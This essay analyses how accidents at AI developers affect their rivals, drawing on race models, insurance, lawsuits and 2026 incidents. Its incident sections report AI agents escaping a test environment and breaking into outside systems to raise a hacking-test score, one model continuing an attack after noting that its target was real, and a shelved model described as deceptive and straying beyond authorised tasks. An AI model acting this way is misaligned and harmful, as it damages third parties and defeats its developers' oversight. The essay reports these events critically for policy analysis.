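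But insurance can make companies less careful because someone else pays for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. If a policy covers $80 million of a $100 million loss and the premium is the same whatever the company does, the company stands to lose only $20 million. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's checks and prices more than offset this effect. Some insurers have charged too little to win customers, or made only superficial checks.

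Trout argues that insurance is most promising for catastrophes that harm people other than a company's own customers, since competition does little to prevent those. Trout proposes requiring frontier AI developers to insure against catastrophic risks, ideally through a single mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so the proposal deserves some scepticism, although that company did not fund the research.

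A mutual insurer would deal with part of the contagion problem. If five developers owned one equally and it paid $1 billion after an accident, each would bear $200 million, including the four that had done nothing wrong, so they would all have a direct financial reason to check on each other, much as nuclear operators do. But they would also need to reveal sensitive information to an insurer that their competitors partly own. And nobody has enough experience of AI catastrophes to set accurate premiums, so a careless developer might pay no more than a careful one.

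### Incident reporting

Companies can avoid repeating each other's mistakes only if they hear about them. Rules that require companies to report accidents and near misses can spread this information, and they let a regulator notice a pattern that no single company could see. If the reports are public, customers and insurers can tell careful companies from careless ones. Each company's reputation then depends less on its rivals' conduct, and a careful company can profit from its care. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because American law required plants to publish their emissions.

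The main argument against reporting rules is that an honest report can harm the company that files it. Victims can use it in court, journalists can write about it, and rivals can learn from it for free. A company that reports every near miss may look more dangerous than one that hides them. The American Petroleum Institute opposed changes to reporting rules that would have helped identify offshore safety risks. Employees can also be afraid to report problems. Weeks before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, 46% of the rig's crew members surveyed thought that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

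Confidential reporting reduces these drawbacks, which is partly why INPO keeps its grades confidential. But the public then can't tell which plants are safe, so the operators still share a reputation. This keeps pressure on them to police each other, though the best operator gets little credit for being safer than the worst.

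## What do models of the AI race predict when one developer fails?

In most formal models of the AI race, a disaster ruins every developer, whichever one caused it. A plane crash or a drug withdrawal, by contrast, leaves rivals in business to gain or lose from it. These models can show why developers race and how much safety they give up, but not directly how one developer's failure affects the others. In a few models, only the careless developer suffers, which gives its rivals a stronger reason to be careful.

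### A disaster that ruins every team

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents the best-known model, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates and extends it. In the model, several teams race to build an AI powerful enough to transform society. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every team with nothing.

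In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values winning without a disaster at 1, another team doing so at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. They call *e* enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if it is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

When teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on how far ahead it is. Suppose its capability is 0.2 higher than the runner-up's, and *e* is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.6, the runner-up can win by choosing just under 0.4. That is worth almost 0.4 to it, while losing is worth only 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so it cuts its safety and overtakes. If the leader chooses 0.4, the runner-up gets 0.2 whether it overtakes or not, and has no reason to try. In general, the leader can afford

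safety = lead / *e*,

up to the maximum of 1.

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because the runner-up is usually closer behind the leader. With *n* teams, the average lead is μ / (*n* + 1). If μ and *e* are both 1, the average risk of disaster is 1 − 1 / (*n* + 1), or 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the risk can rise when teams learn each other's capabilities.

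Bova and colleagues add a promise that the winner will give away part of its profits. This makes losing less bad, so developers take fewer risks. If the winner gives half to causes that every team values as much as its own profits, *e* falls by half, and the leader in the example can double its safety to 0.8.

This model can apply even if the disaster kills no one. Bova and colleagues point out that every team would also end up with nothing if an accident led to a complete ban on the technology, which would be the most extreme form of contagion. The model does not cover a three-month freeze like the one that followed Baidu's outage, or an accident that makes one team lose its lead.

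### An exposed developer and its safe rival

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which a careless developer can fail alone. The model uses evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when players copy whoever earns more.

Two developers compete over many rounds. In each round they share a market benefit *b* in proportion to their speed. A safe developer has a speed of 1 and pays a safety cost *c*. An unsafe one has a higher speed *s* and pays nothing. But with probability *p*, its carelessness comes to light, customers reject its product, and it earns nothing in that round. A safe rival then receives the whole benefit, so there is switching but no contagion. When a safe and an unsafe developer meet, they earn on average

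safe: −*c* + (1 − *p*) × *b* / (*s* + 1) + *p* × *b*

unsafe: (1 − *p*) × *s* × *b* / (*s* + 1).

Suppose *b* is 4, *c* is 1, *s* is 1.5 and *p* is 0.5. Without exposure, the safe developer's share of the benefit is 1.6 and the unsafe developer's is 2.4. On average, the safe developer earns −1 + 0.8 + 2 = 1.8 and the unsafe one earns 1.2. With the same *b*, *c* and *s*, the safe developer earns more than the unsafe one if the chance of exposure is above 37.5%.

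A developer can beat its rival and still earn less than it would have by choosing differently. It should compare what it would earn from being safe with what it would earn from being unsafe, given what its rival does. The table shows these earnings at a 50% chance of exposure. The last column shows a variation that Cimpeanu and colleagues do not consider, in which neither developer earns anything from the market in a round when either is exposed.

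| Own choice | Rival's choice | Exposure ruins only the exposed developer | Exposure ruins both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 1.5 | 0.5 |

If exposure ruins only the exposed developer, a developer does best to be safe when its rival is careless, because it will often win the whole market, and careless when its rival is safe. If exposure ruins both, it does best to be careless whatever its rival does. Each developer then earns 0.5, although each would earn 1 if both were safe.

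If exposure ruins only the developer exposed, safety is the better choice whatever the rival does once the chance of exposure is above about 58%. If exposure ruins both developers, safety is still the better choice above 58% when the rival is safe, because the developer can then avoid exposure altogether. When the rival is careless, safety is never the better choice, however likely exposure is. Two careless developers would therefore stay careless even above 58%, although two safe ones would stay safe.

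Real accidents usually fall between these extremes. Suppose that after a careless rival's exposure, the safe developer receives a share *f* of the whole benefit. At a 50% chance of exposure, being safe against a careless rival earns −0.2 + 2*f*, and being careless earns 0.5 + *f*. Being safe therefore earns more if *f* is above 70%. The safe developer's normal share is 40%, so it would have to keep its own customers and gain more than half of its rival's.

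### When the final prize matters more than customers

Exposure matters much less if the developers are competing for a large prize. In the same game, the first developer to complete a set number of steps wins the prize. With Cimpeanu and colleagues' values for a short race, the prize is 10,000 and a safe developer needs 100 rounds to finish, so the prize is worth 100 a round to it. A developer that works 1.5 times as fast earns the equivalent of 150 a round, so the chance of losing a market worth 4 hardly affects its decision.

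A second risk is that a winner that ignored safety may have a disaster at the end of the race and lose everything. Even if the chance of this were 90%, an unsafe developer racing a safe one would expect a payoff of about 15 a round, compared with 1.8 for its rival. If unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, developers as a group do better by being safe once the chance of disaster is above 33%, but unsafe behavior tends to spread until that chance reaches 78%.

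In the game, the safe developer also doesn't get the prize if the winner has a disaster. This assumption is questionable for a commercial race, where the runner-up could finish a few months later and take the market, as Novartis and Kite did after the deaths in Juno's trial. That possibility would make being careful and finishing second more valuable than it is in the game.

Simulations suggest that unsafe behaviour also depends on who competes with whom. It was less common when a few developers competed with many others and the rest with only a few. When every developer had the same number of competitors, it stayed about as common as before.

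### How much faster do developers race?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) numerically models a race in which a catastrophe at any developer destroys every developer's stake. The race starts with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three developers chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable, and finishing earlier improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize.

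When they race, they finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the same research share for all three, the share that was best for them jointly would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%. The difference comes from what each developer demands in return for waiting. It accepts another month's delay only if that lowers the cumulative hazard, a measure of the total danger, by at least

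*N* × *r* + κ × (*N* − 1) × π,

where *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning (0.075), and π is the prize's share of what the industry would be worth at the end (0.5). With three developers, the first part is 0.75% and the second 7.5%. Under a common rule the threshold would be only 0.25%, because nobody could get ahead by hurrying and the rule would count the danger to all three.

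The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a published scenario, not forecasts, and Gan fitted κ to match the assumed speed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25%, a common rule would cut it to about 4%. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size, but even the direction depends on safety research progressing while developers wait. Without that progress, slowing down would only prolong the danger.

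Devoting more computing power to safety reduces the risk less than it otherwise would, because developers use the extra safety to go faster. If all three developers raised safety's share of their computing power from 5% to 25%, they would also raise research's share from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited their research. Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026, in which AI companies agreed to safety controls and audits, to have this weakness because it doesn't limit speed.

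In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also assume that a catastrophe harms everyone. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people, and divide limited resources between speed and safety. The more firms there are, the larger the share each puts into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect them whether they took part or not, so they may as well try to win (quoted in UChicago Harris, 2026).

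### Does one developer's slowdown slow the others?

An accident often forces a company to slow down, so it matters how rivals respond to a slower competitor. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals should slow down too if one firm can convincingly commit to caution, according to UChicago Harris.

In Gan's model, how rivals respond to one developer's slowdown depends on the size of the prize. If the prize is more than *N* × (*N* − 2) times what a developer keeps without winning, where *N* is the number of developers, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. With three developers the threshold is three times, which is exactly the size of the prize under Gan's main assumptions, so a small slowdown doesn't change the rivals' pace. But if one developer almost stops its research, the other two cut their research share from 50%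 to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is only about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change their speed at any time and react to each other. Safety research advances at a steady rate *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows with its own progress at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a rate β. The outcome depends on the hazard, roughly the rate at which disaster would strike if both raced:

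- Below (1 − *g*) × (α − β), the firms race, and they can't sustain an agreement to keep pace with safety research.
- Between that and (1 − *g*) × α, both racing and keeping pace are stable, so what happens depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- Above (1 − *g*) × α, keeping pace is stable and racing no matter what isn't.

If α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. In an example from the middle range, a leader that slowed until its rival caught up earned only 1.5% less than if it had kept racing, even though the rival never slowed. The leader would still race to avoid that small loss.

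Keeping pace is harder if firms can hide their progress. If a new system takes six months to become public, a firm can secretly work at full speed and gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. In the middle range, a long enough delay makes any mutual slowdown unstable.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a related model in which firms can only stop for good, and the danger comes from developing the technology further, not from having it. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a predictable point. Both may race until disaster is certain if the news travels too slowly, or if each thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops. A developer that publicly halted its work after an accident would remove the delay in the news. It might not convince rivals that it was the kind that stops for good, since they would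 expect it to resume once it had fixed the fault.

### What the models imply about a survivable accident

Only Cimpeanu and colleagues' game includes an accident that a developer can survive and its rival can respond to. That accident is exposure, after which the developer loses one round's benefit and the race continues. In the models by Armstrong, Bueno de Mesquita, Gan, and Fudenberg and Koh, the only disaster is final and affects everyone, so they can't be used to predict whether a fatal accident at one developer would help or harm its rivals. But they do cover races with fewer developers, a bigger lead or greater danger, and a survivable accident could cause any of these.

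If an accident closed one of the three developers in Gan's model, the other two would cut their research share to 11%, take almost 28 months and face a 53% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%. This calculation assumes that two developers working at a given pace are together as dangerous as three, so the drop in risk comes entirely from weaker competition. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that risk falls when fewer firms share the same total resources. That would happen if the failed developer's staff and computing power went to its rivals, much as Uber's self-driving unit went to Aurora.

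In Gan's model, a one-year delay would cut a developer's chance of winning the prize from 33% to 17% and raise each rival's to 42%, even if none of the developer's customers switched. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the effect on safety depends on which developer has the accident. The race becomes safer if the runner-up has it, because the leader can then take more precautions without losing its lead. The race becomes more dangerous if the accident halves the leader's lead, which in the earlier example would lower the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.2.

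Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* implies a different outcome. In its model, the firm that has fallen behind always races to catch up, and the leader may slow down to let it. The leader may do so because the danger depends only on the most advanced AI, and once the firms are level, both can advance at the pace of safety research. But the leader doesn't slow down if safety research is too far behind, or if the danger is so low that the firms would race anyway.

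An accident may convince developers that the technology is more dangerous than they thought. In the numerical example for *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, if their estimate of the hazard rises from 0.4 to 0.9, keeping pace becomes possible, but they could still continue to race. Only an estimate above 1 would rule out racing.

The effect on the stopping point can be large. In one version of *Racing to Ruin*, in which firms share a market according to how advanced they are, both stop by

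(1 / κ) × ln((β + γ / 2) / λ₀).

Here λ₀ is the initial hazard, κ is how fast it grows, β is how much profits grow with progress and γ is how much being ahead matters. With Fudenberg and Koh's values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 1, the firms stop by about 3.5 units of development. If an accident showed that the danger was twice as high from the start, they would stop by 1.7 units, and firms already past that point would stop immediately.

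### Would developers heed a warning?

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, argues that disasters short of total ruin will not slow the race to AGI. In Tan's model, two countries compete to build it. If ruin would harm a country just as much whichever of the two caused it, that harm counts equally against racing and waiting, so the choice depends only on the value of being first. A smaller disaster doesn't reduce that value, so both continue. Tan concludes that the race stops only if the country or company responsible bears much more of the harm itself, or if coming second is worth something.

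This argument assumes that joining the race does not make ruin much more likely. In Gan's model it does, so each developer has some reason to hold back, though too little. Tan also assumes that a smaller disaster leaves the prize and the rules unchanged. Accidents have often changed the rules, as when China stopped issuing permits to any robotaxi company. The argument is therefore more convincing for countries, which no regulator can stop, than for companies.

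Developers may also doubt a warning that comes from a competitor. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* describes two developers, each with private evidence about an approaching danger, who must decide whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show each other their evidence. A developer may wait for stronger evidence than it should because it fears losing its position, so even a compelling warning can fail to make both developers act. If a developer discloses only its most alarming evidence, its rival may suspect it of exaggerating to slow the rival down. A warning is most credible when the rival could soon verify the evidence itself.

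A fatal accident is more credible than such a warning, because a developer is unlikely to stage one to mislead a competitor. But rivals may still disagree about the cause. The developer responsible has an interest in saying that everyone's systems share the flaw, while its rivals have an interest in saying that theirs don't.

### Do people take more risks when they fall behind?

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested some of these ideas on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online and paired them as companies in a technology race. In each round, each company chose either safe development, which moved it forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The company ahead at the end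 won a prize of 100 units, far more than it could earn in a round. But a winner that had chosen unsafe development could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of this rose with the share of its choices that were unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

In the main planned comparison, participants chose unsafe development about as often with a maximum risk of 90% as with 60%. They chose it more often in the 10% group, which Fernández Domingos and Han added later. Participants' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

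In a later analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, each step that a participant was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34% when both participants had played safe in the previous round. The evidence is weak because the effect is barely significant (*p* = 0.048) and is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out what participants chose in the first round (*p* = 0.113).

It also doesn't hold for participants who had just made an unsafe choice themselves. For them, the estimates link each step behind to roughly 15% to 20% lower odds of making another. The study's title therefore overstates what the data support.

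The clearest result is that a participant was more likely to take a risk after the other had made an unsafe choice than after both had played safe. When the two were about level, the odds were more than 80% higher. This is a correlation and may not show imitation, since earlier rounds influenced both players. The result fits the version of the exposure game in which a careless developer ruins both, because being careful against a careless rival is the worst choice there. It fits less well with the private version, in which a careful developer hopes to profit from its rival's failure. The experiment doesn't match either version exactly, because its setbacks were private but came only at the end, when a rival could no longer respond.

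For the same reason, no participant had an accident and then had to decide how to continue. At most, the experiment suggests that a developer set back by its own accident might cut safety to catch up, particularly if it had been careful before. The accident could just as well make it more cautious, since it would have experienced a danger that the participants only read about in the instructions. Its rivals might cut corners too if they learned that it had done so to get ahead, or avoid doing so if they saw the consequences.

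A real developer may also be unable to speed up after an accident. Participants who fell behind could choose to go faster in the next round, but Guidant submitted no new defibrillator for years after its recalls.

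## What have failures at AI developers done to their rivals so far?

Families have blamed chatbots made by Character.AI and OpenAI for several suicides. In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' computers, though nobody died. Both kinds of failure are harder to interpret than a plane crash. People disagree about whether a chatbot caused a death. The three companies whose agents broke into computers disclosed it within just over two weeks of each other, so it is hard to say which of them could have gained from the others' trouble.

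### The lawsuits over deaths

Character.AI lets users chat with AI versions of real or fictional people. The first suit against it concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had sexualised conversations with a chatbot based on a television character before he died by suicide. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle this and other cases (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). They did not disclose the terms, and the court filings contain no admission of liability. The agreement also covers Character.AI's two founders (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). Because of the settlement, no court decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Setzer's death.

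The suits against OpenAI are still going on. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, alleges that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach", and OpenAI denies that its product was responsible for his death. A mother alleges in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's suicide. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced another suit in October over the death of a 15-year-old. OpenAI can still contest all of these allegations.

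Google competed with Character.AI, but the families sued Google too. In August 2024 it had rehired Character.AI's founders and licensed some of the company's technology in a $2.7 billion deal. The families' lawyers argued that the founders had developed the underlying technology at Google before they left in 2021. A rival that takes on a competitor's staff and technology can therefore face the same lawsuits.

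### What the deaths changed for other chatbot companies

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. They were Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Instagram, Meta, Snap and xAI were not defendants in the suits described above, but they had to answer the same questions as the other three, including how they make money from users' engagement.

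This is a mild form of contagion. The FTC used its power to conduct studies without a specific law-enforcement purpose, so the orders took up rivals' time and required them to disclose some confidential information, but did not stop them from selling anything. The connection with the lawsuits is an inference, because the FTC cited the risk that children will trust chatbots and form relationships with them, and didn't mention any particular death in its announcement.

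State laws go further. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) lists laws in California, New York and Connecticut that restrict companion chatbots. California's law lets people sue a company directly instead of waiting for a regulator to act. By August 2026, state legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). These measures apply to the whole industry, and a start-up will find it harder than Google to comply with dozens of different state laws.

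The deaths probably aren't the only reason for the bills. Ambrose argues that every new technology prompts laws to protect children, and that many of these bills copy ideas such as age verification from social-media laws. Some legislators would presumably have proposed them even without the deaths. Rivals are also sometimes penalized for their own conduct. Italy fined Replika, a competing companion app, €5 million over its age checks.

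Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would ban users under 18 from open-ended chats and introduce age checks. It said these measures went further than its competitors'. If so, teenagers who still wanted a companion could find one with looser rules elsewhere. In July, a survey by the non-profit Common Sense Media had found that 72% of American teenagers had tried AI companions and that more than half used them regularly.

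Some switching therefore seems likely, although the evidence for it is the size of the demand rather than any competitor's user numbers. A company that adds a safeguard after a death may send its most vulnerable users to a less careful rival, which is an argument for applying age limits to the whole industry.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Florida had done in June. They accuse it of claiming that harmful products were safe and of collecting children's data without proper consent. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that many of the claims echo those that Meta settled in August over its social networks. Lawyers can reuse a successful argument against another company, as they did here by applying one about social media to chatbots.

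The nine states' suits target OpenAI rather than the whole industry, so for now its competitors can go on selling similar products while OpenAI pays to defend itself. A competitor could be sued next, because the attorneys general object to chatbots that flatter users and imitate human emotion, and other companies' chatbots may do the same.

The attorneys general are suing mostly over other harms, but they also cite OpenAI's recent admissions about agents that committed computer crimes, which killed nobody. Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests its agents.

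### The break-ins of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The models were trying to get a better score on a test of hacking ability. OpenAI called this "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration but said that no company working in secret would solve AI safety. This argument also promotes Hugging Face's business, which depends on openly shared models.

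In an earlier incident, in June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, Fortune reported.

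OpenAI's July disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began a review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It checked 141,006 test runs in which its model, Claude, could have reached the internet. Across six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

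This is a clear case of technological learning. Anthropic says it started the review because of OpenAI's disclosure, and the dates are consistent with that. Without the disclosure, Anthropic might have taken months longer to find the incidents. Learning from OpenAI also had drawbacks for Anthropic, which had to pause a type of test it uses to prepare models for release and then publish an embarrassing report.

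Meta confirmed a similar incident in early August. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* that the news came a day after Meta launched a coding agent to compete with products from OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* calls it the third such case in recent weeks. Customers might have been looking for an alternative when Meta entered the market, but the incident made it hard for Meta to present itself as the safer choice.

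Anthropic and Meta also shared a supplier, Irregular, which tests AI models for developers. Anthropic's three incidents and Meta's all involved Irregular, and in each case the model had unintended internet access. Anthropic attributes its incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Similar mistakes at one small contractor can therefore embarrass two competitors at once.

Anthropic argued that its incidents were quite different from OpenAI's. OpenAI's models had broken out of a closed environment, whereas Claude had an open connection and had been wrongly told that it had none. Anthropic therefore attributed the incidents more to how it ran the tests than to the model. The difference is real, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in emphasising it. Anthropic also reported that an older model continued its attack after writing in its reasoning that the target was real.

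Further disclosures weakened any claim that Anthropic was the safer company. It reported a fourth break-in in September (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*). In October it revealed that its agents had meddled with government websites during testing (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*).

When Cruise's robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, Waymo could point out that its own cars ran on different software and had not done the same. AI developers couldn't use that defence in the summer of 2026, because they checked their own systems and found similar failures.

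### Did any developer slow down?

OpenAI slowed down after its own incident, but only briefly or in part. Chief executive Sam Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* says the pause covered parts of OpenAI's frontier development. In early September, about six weeks after the disclosure, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which made large gains in science, coding and cybersecurity.

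Competitors seem to have slowed even less. Neither Anthropic's report in July nor Meta's statement in August mentioned delaying a model. Either company may have privately postponed a launch it had never announced, but the only interruption Anthropic reported at the time was to its cybersecurity tests.

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". It urges the American government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. The signatories say competition prevents any company from slowing down alone, as most race models also predict. Altman said OpenAI had helped word the petition.

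The petition is evidence that concern had spread across the industry, but the Hugging Face break-in was only one cause. Axios also mentions a model Anthropic described in April that had found security flaws unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June, before OpenAI disclosed anything, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause development. The petition doesn't itself slow anyone, since it asks governments to do what the signatories think their employers can't do alone.

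Some of OpenAI's leaders were just as worried. Three days after the company released GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting an AI system to do what its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer". A company's public statements of concern are therefore a poor guide to whether it will slow down.

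An accident can also help rivals if researchers leave for a company they trust more. But Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly and did not want to contribute to a race between them. One resignation proves little, though a researcher who objects to the race has no reason to join another company in it.

### Governments acted against several companies at once

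The FTC's new investigation became public on 30 September 2026, a day after technology leaders signed an agreement at the White House to regulate themselves, according to Ruberry (2026) in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*. It extended beyond the two best-known developers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents about security incidents, safeguards and marketing, each more than 50 pages long. The FTC also plans to make top executives testify, according to an unnamed source cited by Curi (2026) in *Scoop*.

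Unlike the FTC's 2025 orders, which Anthropic did not receive, these demands could lead to a lawsuit. Anthropic had incidents of its own to explain, so its inclusion this time wasn't only a result of OpenAI's problems. It found the first of these incidents by following up on OpenAI's disclosure, then published them voluntarily. If publishing such findings leads to subpoenas, the next developer may be less willing to search its records.

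A clearer case of contagion began with Anthropic. In early October the administration's Super Intelligence Force, which the FTC's chair helps to lead, accused Anthropic of "fraudulent" use of government systems. In response, the group announced a rule requiring all companies in the industry, including Anthropic's competitors, to immediately report incidents and fix the problem. Curi directly connects the rule to Anthropic's failure but gives less detail about how the government will enforce it, so the burden on competitors is unclear.

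The White House agreement, the Accord on Super Intelligence, also treats companies alike. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Google, Nvidia and SpaceX made the same commitments as Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, whose agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

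These commitments are voluntary, and they probably do little to change which developers are ahead, because the leading American developers all have to do the same work. A developer outside the accord, such as a Chinese one, can skip that work. American officials had already rejected anything stronger for that reason. In September the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't.

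It is reasonably certain that government action reached companies that had not disclosed any break-in, but less certain that the break-ins caused all of it. Curi describes the FTC's demands as one of several steps the administration took after the incidents, but by then officials were also responding to lawsuits over children and to rapid gains in the models' capabilities. The connection is more direct in Australia, where Information Age reported in November that the government was planning a crackdown on AI after the Medicare breach. If the crackdown results in new laws, OpenAI's competitors may have to comply with them too.

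The AI cases look more like China's response to Xiaomi's crash, when officials called in representatives of carmakers that sold similar systems, than like the American robotaxi cases, in which regulators acted against one company at a time. By October 2026, three AI developers had disclosed the same kind of failure, so officials had little reason to think that only one developer was at fault.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

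On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

OpenAI found the problem before the release, so this was not an accident, but it may still be an effect of the earlier incidents. OpenAI said in November that stricter requirements were slowing its releases, but the timing alone can't show that the July break-in made the requirements stricter.

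OpenAI's rivals gained a little time. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, six weeks after the news, and the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked it first. OpenAI released its replacement model, GPT-6.2 Astra, the same month, within about two months of the decision. It also kept launching products in the meantime, and in early October it began offering ChatGPT users Dots, a system of autonomous agents.

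Six weeks is far too short to develop a frontier model, so OpenAI's decision can't be why Anthropic built Fable 5.2. At most, the decision could have led Anthropic to change the release date. Medical-device makers may have similarly brought forward nearly finished products when their competitors had recalls. Anthropic could also have used the extra time for more safety tests. The dates fit either choice, as well as a schedule Anthropic set before it knew about OpenAI's problem.

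Anthropic's first place in the ranking is equally weak evidence that customers switched. GPT-6.1 Astra might have ranked lower anyway, and customers don't necessarily buy the model with the highest score. The case does show that a leading developer can give up a planned release and remain among the leaders, at least if the delay is short.

### Did customers or investors switch?

Business customers are the most likely to react to a break-in, because they give agents access to their own systems. Patrick Moorhead, a business technology analyst, told Osmonbekov that the incidents had eroded trust in frontier models and that security now mattered more when companies chose a supplier. He expected the developers to have trouble with customers as a result. This is one expert's impression from the first weeks, not a measurement of spending. It concerns frontier models in general, so it suggests contagion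 more than a shift from one developer to another.

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, Fortune reported in December, citing The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI says that it is growing rapidly. Many outlets had reported a higher figure of $70 billion in September, but that figure counted sales through partners in full, according to Axios, so comparing it with the latest one would wrongly suggest that revenue had collapsed and customers had left.

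OpenAI's revenue probably kept rising in the two months after the July break-in was disclosed, so an immediate rush of customers to competitors seems unlikely. The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion from July to September, almost three times as much as a year earlier. That is an average annual rate of $40 billion, and the rate was near $50 billion by the end of September. However, these figures come from different reports, which may not count sales in the same way, and customers with annual contracts can't leave immediately.

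The same growth suggests that the lawsuits over deaths had not driven away many customers either. It doesn't rule out smaller losses, for example among parents, because the total also includes business customers who have no reason to react to those cases.

Several things could explain why growth stalled in October and November. OpenAI had shelved a model, nine states were suing it, and competitors had strong products. AI was also getting cheaper. Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November, matched the overall score of GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task, so customers could pay OpenAI less for the same work. Separating these causes would require knowing how much the same customers spent with each developer before and after the incidents.

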